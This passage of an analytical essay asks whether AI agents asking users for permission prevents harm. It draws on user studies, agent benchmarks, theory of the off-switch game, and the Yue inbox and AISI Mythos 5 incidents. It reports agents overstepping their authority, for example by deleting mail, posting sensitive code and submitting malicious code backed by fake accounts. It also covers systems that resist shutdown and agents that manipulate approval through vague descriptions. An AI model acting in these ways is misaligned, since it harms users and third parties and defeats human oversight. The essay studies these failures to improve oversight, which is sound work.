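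Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked. They still felt about as much in control as the other participants. Yan couldn't establish why they approved more, and the comparison isn't entirely fair because this group was asked only about actions covered by their own "ask" rules.

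The 60% is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, though the two aren't directly comparable. Yan's participants made only 18 decisions, and many of the actions were unwanted. They also read plain-language descriptions that included the amount of money, the recipient or the data involved. Some of the unrequested actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, were harmless enough that approving them was reasonable.

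Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested the content of the prompt more directly. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called *report.csv*, which looks harmless but contains the raw invoice data. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four kinds of prompt.

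| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

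In the last version, the reviewer read that the file came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. The reviewer then had to decide whether that was acceptable, so this version was very close to an outcome question. If users in the inbox example responded at these rates, the question would be worth about 2.4 with the consequence stated and 1.5 with the short description, after allowing for good actions wrongly refused. The fuller prompt would be the better choice if the extra 17 seconds reduced its value to the user by less than about 1.

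Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the plausible range was from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either version. Half of the requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers a good reason to keep reading. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when unsafe requests are rare, as they would be for someone whose agent asks about hundreds of newsletters before it asks about a lease.

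## Does asking prevent harm or only postpone it?

A question prevents harm if the harmful action never happens or happens in a safer form, such as archiving old mail instead of deleting it. If the same action follows anyway, the question has only postponed the harm. For example, when a user reads the question carefully and tells an agent not to delete an old email containing a lease, the agent still has to leave that email alone, both now and in next month's clean-up.

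Asking postpones the harm by only a few seconds if the user approves the deletion without reading the question. If the user says no but approves the same plan in a hurry a month later, asking has still only postponed the harm. If the user reads about the lease and does want it gone, there was no harm to prevent, provided nobody else needs it. An agent can also ask after it has acted, which is too late to prevent or postpone the harm.

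A fair test compares what happens after the question with what would have happened without it. If an agent would have kept the lease anyway, its question shouldn't get credit for preventing harm. Studies of agents rarely make this comparison directly, but they show how often agents ask and what they do before and after asking.

### What answers could have changed

*AM-Bench*, from October 2026, estimates how much agents would gain if someone answered their questions. The researchers adapted 48 computing and office tasks, such as setting permissions on a shared folder or finding a meeting time across time zones. They wrote one complete version of each request and six that blurred or left out the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

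A program checked whether the agent had finished the task and whether it had complied with the intended constraints, including any that had been removed from the request. A run counted as a success only if the agent did both. With complete requests, agents complied in 98.7% of runs and succeeded in 76.5%. When the constraints were missing, agents finished the task about as often, but they complied in only 4.7% of runs and never succeeded.

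In one pairing, the agent created a cloud storage bucket in all six runs, three with the complete request and three with the constraints missing. In each run without the constraints, it also opened an account profile and a packet of root credentials, which someone checking only for the bucket would have missed.

Nobody answered the agents' questions during the test. To estimate the effect of an answer, the researchers took each run that included a question and replaced its result with the average result for the same task, model and harness when the request was complete:

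$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1-C)\,J + C\,F$$

Here $J$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it didn't, $C$ is 1 if the agent asked a question, and $F$ is the success rate with the complete request. The overall gain is therefore the share of runs in which the agent asked a question, multiplied by the average gain in those runs.

| Problem with the request | Runs with a question | Gain in success, runs with a question | Gain in success, all runs |
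|---|---|---|---|
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 76 points | 24.1 points |
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 50 points | 6.6 points |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 62 points | 9.6 points |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 56 points | 6.6 points |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 65 points | 3.2 points |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 54 points | 3.1 points |

Answers would raise success by about 15 points when the goal was unclear and 3 points when the constraints were, averaged over the missing and ambiguous versions. Most of that difference comes from how often agents asked. They asked more than six times as often when the goal was missing as when constraints were missing. When they did ask, the estimated gains were fairly close, at 76 points with the goal missing and 65 with constraints missing.

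The compliance estimate works the same way. In 1,000 runs with the constraints missing, about 47 would comply and 49 would include a question. The method assumes that nearly all of those 49 would comply once the user had answered, which adds about 47 compliant runs and raises the rate from 4.7% to 9.4%. The other 951 runs are unchanged because the agent never asked. If half the runs had included a question, and those runs were otherwise typical, the same method would give a compliance rate of about 52%.

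How often the same model asked depended heavily on the harness. When constraints were missing, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 25.7% of its runs in a harness called NullClaw, which raised its success rate by an estimated 15 points. In OpenClaw, the software Summer Yue was using when she lost her email, it asked in none of its 144 runs and gained nothing.

These estimates probably overstate the benefit of asking. The method gives full credit for any question about the task, so an agent that asked only where to save a file would count as having learned the constraints. It also assumes that the answer is complete, although the people who played the operator in Ask2Decide often left out the fact the agent needed. Finally, it ignores any violation the agent committed before asking.

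The test may judge the agents too harshly, however. In the version of the meeting task with no constraints, the user tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". This version also omits a warning, included in the complete version's description of one tool, that the tool exposes protected credentials. An agent that opens the material is doing roughly what the user suggested and has little reason to ask first. Restoring the warning might prevent more violations than teaching the agent to ask.

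The larger gains for unclear goals also have little to do with harm. Agents with an unclear goal already complied in over 92% of runs, and answers to their questions would raise that by less than one point. They mostly failed by leaving the work unfinished, and an answer would let them finish it. Most of the 15-point gain in success is therefore a gain in usefulness, but a developer who saw only that figure could easily conclude that clarifying questions make agents much safer.

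### Agents that act first and ask later

*AM-Bench* never provides an answer to an agent's question, so it can't show what the agent would do with one. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, tested agents with a simulated user who replied when contacted. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had done more than its user asked and used them to build 286 tasks, called AuthorizationBench.

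Their opening example is close to what happened to Yue. Emily asks an agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. It returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few promotions. In another case, a user asks an agent to diagnose an error in their code and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply that includes sensitive code.

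Agents could complete every task without exceeding their authority, but the software did not stop them from doing so. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, reasoning effort and harness, but more reasoning made almost no difference overall.

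The 19.2% measures overstepping, not harm or ignoring an answer. More than a third of the oversteps were in tasks where the forbidden action did no direct damage, such as deleting Emily's promotions. In matched tasks, agents overstepped at similar rates whether or not the action would cause direct harm (17.9% and 20.8%, a difference that could be due to chance).

Agents that asked the user something before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't ask. This difference looks like prevention, and it appeared for every model and harness. After the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and type of task, the odds of overstepping were still 40% lower when the agent asked.

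But agents chose when to ask, so the runs with questions may have differed in other ways. Perhaps an agent is more likely to ask when the limits of a task are easy to see, and would have respected them anyway. With more reasoning effort, two of the models asked more often, but only one of them overstepped less. GPT-5.6 Sol went from asking in 36% of runs to 51%, and its rate of overstepping fell from 17.0% to 13.9%. Claude Sonnet 5 went from asking in 40% of runs to 51%, but its rate of overstepping rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Zhang and colleagues say studies with real users are needed before anyone treats the association as a benefit of asking.

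The timing of the questions is more informative:

| | Runs | Runs with an overstep |
|---|---|---|
| Agent never asked | 4,616 | 1,002 |
| Agent asked only after its first overstep | 214 | 214 |
| Agent asked before any overstep | 2,034 | 99 |

In 1,216 of the 1,315 runs with an overstep (92%), the agent overstepped before it had asked anything. The simulated user had instructions to refuse any forbidden action the agent proposed, but in these runs it had no chance to do so. If the agent reported the action afterwards, the user told it to stop and finish.

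The remaining 99 runs are the only ones in which the first overstep could have followed a refusal. Even there, the agent may have asked about something else, such as the format of a report, and then overstepped without mentioning it. So among agents that asked before overstepping, at most about 5% went on to do what the user had just refused. (This doesn't count agents that overstepped, heard a refusal and then overstepped again.)

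The 5% can't be compared directly with the 21.7% for agents that never asked. An agent that oversteps in its first minute has no chance to ask first, so the 5% leaves out many of the worst runs. Still, judging by these figures, agents usually seem to keep to an answer, at least over a few minutes. Postponement in the strict sense, where the agent asks, is told "no" and acts anyway, seems much less common than acting without asking.

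The simulated user was also more reliable than a real one. It replied to every message and was designed never to approve a forbidden action, whereas real users approve many of them. With real users, some of the 2,034 runs would probably have ended in a harmful action that the user had approved.

### When an answer doesn't last

IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces Yue's post of 23 February 2026, in which she wrote that she had told the agent in advance to "confirm before acting". The agent did so on her test inbox but not on her main one. By the prevention test, her instruction postponed the harm until the agent reached her main inbox.

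LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* places the failure during compaction (the shortening of a long conversation), and Dataconomy reports that a technical process triggered by the large inbox removed Yue's constraint. Both accounts draw on Yue's own description, so this explanation is plausible but not established. The problem isn't unique to her. One of the pressures that Zhang and colleagues identified from real cases and earlier research is that a large amount of ordinary material can cause an agent to lose an early detail that set the limits of its task.

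AuthorizationBench probably underestimates this risk because its runs were limited to five minutes and 35 turns. An agent that respects a refusal for five minutes may lose track of it after several hours, or in a new conversation the next day.

After the deletions, Yue's agent apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again. But that promise existed only in the conversation, so it could be lost as easily as the original instruction. A user's refusal has to change something outside the conversation to last. The harness could withhold the tool for deleting mail until the user approves a specific list of messages, or it could save the refusal as a rule and check every later action against it.

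If the user refuses to let an agent delete the lease, and the harness records only the rule "do not delete message 37", an agent could later delete the lease by emptying the whole folder with a different command. A rule that protects the file from any command would prevent this. This is one reason to ask about outcomes instead of operations, because the user then says what they want to keep.

### When a model says an action is harmful and takes it anyway

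An agent will ask whether the user wants an outcome only if it notices that an action could do harm and lets this affect what it does. In a July 2026 test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, noticed that its actions could do harm but took them anyway. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic uses in its general releases were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, AISI (2026) reports, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

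Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in a simulation and also questioned the model directly about the situation. The model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that attacking would harm real people. During the task, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The problem was particularly marked in Mythos 5, but models from other developers gave similar results.

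Mythos 5 was carrying out a hacking exercise, so these results don't show how often an email agent would behave this way. They also don't prove that the model recognised the harm while acting, because the researchers' question may have prompted a judgement it hadn't made during the task.

That possibility suggests a practical use for questions that never reach the user. Before a risky action, the harness could describe the situation to the model in a new conversation and ask whether the action would harm anyone. If the answer is yes, the harness would hold the action and ask a person to decide. Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own work more accurately in a new conversation, which supports this design. It works only if the harness can hold the action, since the replay gives little reason to expect the model to stop because of its own answer.

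### Users who want the harm

The theory behind asking assumes that the person who answers would object to a bad result. In the off-switch game, the person blocks an action only if it would leave them worse off. Someone who wants to hurt another person may be pleased with a result that is terrible for the victim and approve it.

Suppose a user tells an agent to clear out a shared account, and the agent asks, "This will permanently delete 340 files that belong to Sam. Do you want that?" A user who had forgotten about Sam's files says no, but one who has fallen out with Sam says yes. The second user also learns from the question that the plan will work, and can lie if the agent asks whether Sam has agreed.

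The value of the question then depends on the mix of users. Imagine 1,000 requests like this one. In 900, Sam has agreed, in 80 the user has forgotten about the files, and in 20 the user wants to destroy them. If the 80 who forgot answer correctly and the 20 lie, the question reduces harmful deletions from 100 to 20. That is a good result for a single question, but it stops none of the deliberate deletions. The agent can't tell from the answers alone which 20 of the 920 users who said yes are lying.

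A question may lead someone to reconsider harm that they intend. The best evidence comes from a large experiment on Twitter that didn't involve agents. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) studied people who were about to post a reply that an algorithm had flagged as offensive. Twitter showed them the text and asked whether they wanted to review it before posting. They could send, edit or delete it.

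The experiment ran for six weeks in early 2021 and included 219,052 users, half of whom never saw the prompt. The next table shows what happened after each prompt. Its breakdown of the edits is based on a sample of 100 that the researchers examined.

| What the user did | Out of 100 prompts |
|---|---|
| Sent the reply unchanged | 69 |
| Edited it without making it less offensive | 14 |
| Edited it to make it less offensive | 8 |
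| Cancelled it | 9 |

By the prevention test, about 17 of every 100 prompts stopped the reply or made it milder, and the other 83 only delayed it. In the sample of 100 edits, 23 changed nothing of substance, 18 disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks, and three made the reply more offensive. A user with a harmful aim could likewise reword a request until an agent stops asking about it, and each question might help them by revealing what triggers the questions.

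A cancelled reply does not count as prevention if its author posts the same insult an hour later. The comparison group makes it possible to check for this. Users who could see prompts sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, compared with 6.20 for the others, a reduction of 6.4%. This is much smaller than 17% partly because Twitter prompted people no more than twice a day, and most offensive replies never triggered a prompt.

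Each user in the prompted group wrote about 1.9 replies that qualified for a prompt. If 9% of those were cancelled for good and another 7% became inoffensive (the share that outside raters accepted after editing), each user would send about 0.3 fewer offensive replies. The actual difference was 0.4. This rough calculation suggests that most people who backed down didn't post the insult later. Some of the remaining difference probably came from people starting fewer offensive replies, since 13% fewer users in the prompted group wrote five or more qualifying replies.

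The prompts didn't noticeably reduce how much people replied. The prompted group posted slightly more replies in total, but the difference could easily be chance. The prompts also slightly reduced offensive responses from other people. Of the responses to prompted users' flagged replies, 2.9% were offensive, compared with 3.1% in the other group.

People who often wrote offensive replies responded to their first prompt much like occasional offenders, with both those who saw one prompt during the experiment and those who saw five or more cancelling that first reply 11% of the time. This mildly encouraging result suggests that even habitual offenders will sometimes reconsider. However, people became more likely to send the reply unchanged with each further prompt, the same pattern that Anthropic's testers showed with dangerous commands.

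Katsaros and colleagues, whose work on the study Twitter funded, designed the prompt for people posting in the heat of the moment. A pop-up is less likely to change the mind of someone who has been planning a fraud for weeks. Twitter's users also had no reason to lie, because they could send the reply whatever they answered. An agent that acts only if the user claims to have permission gives dishonest users a reason to lie.

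To prevent deliberate harm, an agent therefore needs a check that doesn't rely on the user's word. It could ask Sam, or look for a record that Sam agreed. If it can't check and the harm would be serious, refusing is safer than asking, because the question would mainly stop honest users.

### When the delay itself helps

A question that fails to change the user's mind can still do some good if, before the action, the user learns something new, another person looks at the plan, or the agent makes a backup.

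In the inbox example, a user who catches 13.6% of bad actions, the rate for Anthropic's testers, will usually approve the deletion of the lease. Suppose the agent holds the deletion for a day after the user approves it, and there is a 20% chance that the user remembers the lease in that time. If $r$ is the chance that the user catches the mistake at once and $q$ is the chance that they catch it during the wait, the overall chance is

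$$r + (1-r)\,q = 0.136 + 0.864 \times 0.2 \approx 0.31$$

A question with a catch rate of 13.6% was worth 0.68, before subtracting the inconvenience of the interruption. Adding the day's wait raises this to about 1.54. The wait is therefore worthwhile if the inconvenience of a day's delay is less than about 0.86, and few people would mind having an untidy inbox for one more day.

Extra time won't help if nothing reminds the user. The mail service already keeps deleted messages for thirty days, but a user who has forgotten about the lease has no reason to look in the trash. An agent could send a short reminder near the end of that period, naming the lease and the date it will be permanently deleted.

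A second reviewer stopped the harm in the AISI incident. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the developer refused the malicious code. The model hadn't honestly asked permission, and had even tried to influence the decision with fake accounts. But a person who didn't share the model's aims had to accept the code before it could be installed. This is a single case, and another maintainer might have given in, but it shows that a compulsory delay can work against an agent that would never have asked a question. The same arrangement would protect Sam from a user who lies.

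A backup reduces the harm even if everyone approves the mistake. If a copy reduces the harm of losing the lease from 100 to 10, deleting the mail is worth 9 on average, up from 4.5. Asking the inattentive user without making a copy is worth about 5.2, before subtracting the harm of interrupting the user. The agent should therefore make a copy whether or not it asks, and store it where the agent can't delete it. The agent at PocketOS reportedly destroyed the company's backups along with its database. A backup can't help with an action like sending a private document to the wrong person, where a delay before sending would be more useful.

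Waiting for the user's answer can itself cause harm. Suppose an agent notices at 3 a.m. that an intruder is copying files from a user's account. If it asks whether to lock the account and waits until morning, the intruder has several more hours to copy files. Locking the account is easy to reverse, so the agent should lock it first and then ask whether the user wants to keep it locked.

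## Can asking protect a user who knows less than the system?

An agent usually has more information than its user about what it is going to do. The email agent has searched 6,200 messages that the user will probably never reread. But the user knows what they want, and a value-learning system asks questions to find that out. It has no reason to keep asking once it is confident of the answer.

### When the system thinks it has learned enough

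Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as an objection from Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, to research on assistance games by Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. In the article's example, an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It isn't sure which colour that is, so it has a reason to ask about the colour, but not about whether people want paperclips.

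Suppose a person has one of three goals, and the system assigns equal probability to each. Acting on a compromise between them is worth 4 on average. If the person switches the system off and does the job alone, the result is worth 6, because they know their own goal. If these were the only options, the system would let the person switch it off. But it could also stay on, study the person until it knows their goal, and then pursue that goal more capably than they could. If this is worth 9, the system's uncertainty gives it a reason to learn from the person but not to leave the decision to them.

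If the person's goal is one of the three and the system reasons well, this may be fine, since 9 is better than 6 by the person's own standards. It becomes dangerous when the real goal isn't on the list, because the system then picks whichever listed goal best fits the evidence and may treat the person's objections as further evidence about which of the three they hold.

The email agent could make the same mistake on a small scale. Suppose it starts with an estimate that 5% of its deletions would be harmful, and gives this estimate as much weight as 20 past cases. After $n$ approvals and no refusals, its estimate is $1/(20+n)$. If a harmful deletion is 100 times as bad as an interruption and the user always answers correctly, asking is worthwhile only while the estimate is above 1%. After 80 approvals, the agent has no reason to ask. If those 80 messages were all advertisements, and the agent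 puts all old mail from no-reply addresses in one category, it will then delete the lease without asking.

Watching the user more closely might not help. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when an action is ideal for two different goals, seeing a person take it can't make an assistant certain which goal the person has, even if the person almost never makes mistakes. For example, someone who wants only advertisements gone and someone who wants all old mail gone will both delete an old advertisement. Asking whether to delete the lease too would show which goal the user has, but an assistant has a reason to ask only if it still considers both goals possible.

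### A mistake in the system's own formula

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) worked out how a programming error could affect a system that learns what people want. CIRL is the original name for the assistance game, and an incorrigible system is one that doesn't let people correct it or shut it down. In Carey's version of the game, a person recommends actions and the system decides whether to take them. The result also depends on a parameter that only the person knows and that is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

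| | Parameter is 0 | Parameter is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, according to a faulty system | 2 | 54 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |

There is a 10% chance that the system's formula has a plus sign where it should have a minus. A faulty system always takes the risky action, because its formula gives that action the higher value whether the parameter is 0 or 1. The person can tell the system the parameter but can't correct the sign. In 5% of games the system is faulty and the parameter is 1, so the person loses 50. Even with the best possible recommendations from the person, the game is worth about −1 on average.

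Carey then lets the person order a shutdown, which is worth 0, after the system has started on the risky path. The faulty system ignores the order because it expects to gain at least 2 by continuing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a reassuring theorem about the off-switch game, but it doesn't apply here because it assumes that the system's beliefs about the person's preferences are correct.

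If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the system takes the risky one. The person then gets 1 from a working system and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty system finds a route that avoids the point where the order takes effect, it will take it, and the person will again suffer the large loss.

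Rewarding the system for shutting down doesn't reliably solve this. If the reward is large, even a working system shuts itself down, and the game is worth 0. If the reward equals what the system would have expected from continuing, the system is indifferent to being shut down, but even a trivial benefit from avoiding the button would lead it to avoid the button. For example, Carey suggests that it might find another use for the button's physical or computing resources.

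Carey chose the payoffs so that a rare error would outweigh everything else, so the example doesn't show how common such errors are. But less dramatic faults can cause the same problem. In another of his examples, a system follows a person's recommendations for a trial period while testing how well it can predict them. It can't distinguish a good action from a similar but worse one, so it records both as the same action. Its predictions look perfect, and when the trial ends it takes the worse action every time. An email agent that had correctly predicted 80 approvals out of 80 would likewise appear ready to work without supervision.

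### When the user's judgement is unreliable

A system with no faults may also stop asking because its user sometimes answers wrongly. In the signalling game that Benavoli and colleagues analysed, a person shows a system what they like by choosing between pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The system uses these choices to estimate how much the person would like a new recipe. It can then make that recipe, keep the old one or let the person decide. The person makes random errors of judgement, so they often choose wrongly when two recipes are almost equally good.

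Benavoli and colleagues confirmed that a system needs some uncertainty before it will leave the decision to such a person, but uncertainty isn't always enough. Suppose the system estimates that the new recipe is better by $m$, with a standard deviation of $s$, and the person's judgement of each recipe has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the old recipe is worth 0, their result for the value of asking simplifies to

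$$m\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{k}\right) + \frac{s^2}{k}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{m}{k}\right), \qquad k=\sqrt{s^2+2\sigma^2}$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value and $\phi$ is its density. With $m = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, this gives:

| System's uncertainty, $s$ | Make the new recipe | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.26 |

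A system that starts with an uncertainty of 2 should ask. If it sees more choices and its uncertainty falls to 1, it should stop asking, even though the person's judgement is no worse than before. Even unjustified certainty stops a system from asking, so Benavoli and colleagues recommend against building these systems from models that can't measure their own uncertainty. Following this advice helps only if the model's uncertainty covers the relevant mistake, and it doesn't for an agent that puts advertisements and leases in the same category.

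The analysis also assumes that the two sides interact only once and that both know the range of preferences the system started with, though it describes this shared knowledge as unlikely in practice. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows how minor changes to such assumptions can produce a system that resists correction. It examines what happens if the game is repeated, the person isn't fully rational or feedback has a cost. Freedman and Gleave suggest that behaviour short of full corrigibility might still prevent the worst outcomes.

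### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Even a system that shares the user's goal exactly and has a fully rational user may do best by not asking. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this with an agent that has some code for deleting files. The code suits either an old version of the user's operating system or a new one. The agent knows which version the code suits, the user knows which version they have, and all four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these values:

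| | Old-version code | New-version code |
|---|---|---|
| User has the old version | 3 | −5 |
| User has the new version | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the agent always asks "Shall I run it?" and says nothing else. A user with the old version should say no, because running the code is worth −1 on average. A user with the new version should say yes, for an average of 2. Overall, always asking is worth 1.

The agent does better if it runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. When it asks, the user can then infer that the code is for the new version. A user who has the old version says no and gets 0, and a user who has the new version says yes and gets 5. Old-version code is worth 3 when it works and only −1 when it fails. The average is 7/4, the highest possible in this game.

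This result depends on the agent asking permission without describing what it has observed. If the agent could say "This code is for the new version", it could ask every time and the user would always decide correctly, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever the system can pass on everything it has observed, always asking is one of the best policies. This supports using outcome questions rather than bare permission prompts.

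But an email agent can't pass on everything it has observed in 6,200 messages, and partly improving communication can make a system ask less often. Garber and colleagues found games in which allowing the system one more possible message changes it from always asking to almost never asking. Giving the user more information can also lead to fewer questions. In a version of the example with three operating systems, letting the user see their full version number instead of only the first digit raises the average result from 1 to 4/3, but the agent then asks about only one of two kinds of code instead of both.

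If a system knew everything a user knows, even about the user's own preferences, it could decide just as well without asking, so the user would gain nothing from being asked. Few users are in that position, because they know things that the system doesn't, such as whether they have another copy of a lease.

Garber and colleagues don't conclude that a system should avoid questions whenever doing so gives a higher score. The score may leave out some of what the person cares about, so a system that maximises it could still act against that person's wishes. The researchers' model assumes that asking carries no penalty and that there is only one round, and they leave open how often examples like theirs occur in real life.

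### What the question leaves out

A user gives informed consent when they understand what will happen and what the alternatives are before they agree. The email agent has to decide which few of its findings to mention. It could write, "This will remove thousands of newsletters and adverts, along with some older documents. Continue?" That warning is accurate, but many users would say yes without thinking of their lease. "This will destroy your only copy of your lease" would probably get a different answer, but the agent doesn't know whether it is the only copy.

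Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that a system that takes instructions will, by default, expect to succeed more often when its users give it easier instructions, so it has an incentive to influence those users. Suppose training gives an agent 1 point for completing a clean-up and 0 if the user refuses. If users approve a vague description of the clean-up 95% of the time and a precise one 70%, training will favour the vague one, even if the developer never intended that and the agent never says anything false.

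In one version of Garber and colleagues' model, the user doesn't consider what the system's decision to ask reveals. Giving this user more information can make the result worse for both the user and the system, so a system that aims for the best result for the user might have an incentive to keep them less informed.

The ability to ask good outcome questions is also hard to separate from the ability to manipulate. An agent can realise that losing the lease would surprise the user only if it has a model of what they expect. On Arbital, Yudkowsky warns that accurate models of human psychology could bring a system closer to deceiving people if something else goes wrong. Arbital also lists a design called a "behaviorist genie", which models minds only in very limited ways or not at all. It might be worse at manipulation, but it would probably also be worse at predicting which consequences its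 user hasn't thought of.

Yudkowsky also worried that asking some questions could itself do harm. He imagined a system that works out what a far more intelligent version of the user would want. The system reports that this version would want to stare at a glowing spiral for two minutes because it might change their mind, and asks whether the user thinks that is a valid argument. A user who looks at the spiral to find out may already have been affected. The example involves a system far more capable than an email agent, but current models can also try to influence the people who review their work, as Mythos 5 did with its fake accounts in the AISI test.

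A developer who wants to forbid manipulation first has to distinguish it from good advice. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* reviews several attempts and finds none that solves the problem. One would penalise a system for making a person want something different from what they would have wanted if it had done nothing. But true information can also change what someone wants, which is why telling the user about the lease is useful. Another would judge the system by whether it moves the person towards what they would conclude with unlimited time to think. The post describes this as promising as a definition but offers no way to train a system to follow it.

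A third proposal is to build a system that doesn't care what the person ends up wanting. The post's objection is that a good explanation requires caring whether the person understands, and that what people believe affects what they want. This seems less serious for an email agent, because a developer could reward the agent when users can correctly say what a plan will delete, and reward it equally whether they approve or refuse the plan. The agent would still try to change what users believe, but it would gain nothing from their approval. The method would cover only the facts the developer thought to test.

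### Reasons to keep asking

Herd favours checking because it leaves room to correct mistakes. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, he argued that a system that checks with people could help them keep it on course as its tasks become more complex. If a system with fixed values misjudges 5 of 100 important plans, it carries out all five. If the system instead describes each plan first and the user recognises four of the mistakes, it carries out only one of the five. This assumes that the user can recognise a mistake from the description and that the system will accept the correction.

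In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd was less confident about the second assumption. To keep a system from resisting new instructions, he had proposed making future commands its main goal. He saw that this would give it a reason to avoid being shut down, since it couldn't receive commands afterwards. He therefore suggested a ranked list of standing orders: shut down if told to, stay open to new instructions, and only then carry out the current one. He admitted that this felt like "a clumsy hack", but thought current language models could already prioritise several goals fairly well.

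Herd also raised problems that checking doesn't solve. An unauthorised person might trick the system into obeying them, and an authorised one might give foolish or malicious instructions. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and to solve hard problems, and these aims may conflict with following instructions. If a system can remember its conclusions about how to interpret its goals, those conclusions can change what it does in future. It could presumably also reason its way out of checking. Herd still thought following instructions would probably be a better aim for the first highly capable systems than following human values directly, though he didn't think anyone should be building such systems yet.

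A fixed duty to ask doesn't depend on the system's doubts. If the harness requires a question before every permanent deletion, the email agent will ask about the lease even after 80 approvals. Like insurance, the duty is a net loss when the agent's estimates are right and a net gain when they are wrong. Suppose the agent estimates a 0.1% chance of harm, where the harm is a loss of 100 and the interruption is a loss of 1. If the estimate is correct and the user always answers correctly, asking prevents an average loss of 0.1, for a net loss of 0.9. If the real chance is 5%, the net gain is 4. The duty is then worthwhile if the real chance is 5% in more than about 18% of cases. If the user catches only half of the harmful deletions, that threshold rises to about 39%.

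Carey wanted the part of a system that obeys shutdown orders to be small and simple enough for people to verify, so that it would work even if the rest of the system had serious errors. The system would also need a small incentive to keep this part and no incentive to remove or ignore it. He thought such a design was feasible but didn't provide one. A fixed rule requiring the system to ask needs the same protection, and it must cover the harmful action. Even then, an agent could comply by asking a misleading question, such as one about "some older documents".

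Another AI system could help the user judge the plan. In the discussion on Arbital, Christiano argued that human judgement should mean the judgement of people working with other AI systems. A second system could search the mailbox and tell the user what the first system left out of its question. But Christiano warned that consulting these systems may require further human decisions, so the effort could grow exponentially. If every check raised two more questions that needed checking, five levels of checks would add 62 questions.

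This kind of help also assumes that the second system doesn't share the first one's mistakes or incentives. Kim and colleagues found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. If both systems earn rewards for completed tasks, both also gain from a "yes". Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* whether agents that defer to people when alone still do so when they interact. An agent that would normally wait for an answer may act at once if it expects another agent to act first.

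A second system would be more useful if it had its own access to the mailbox and earned rewards only for finding omissions. If it reports a lease that the first system didn't mention, the user can open that one message and check. But when the systems disagree about something the user can't check, such as whether some code is safe, the user still has to decide which one to trust.
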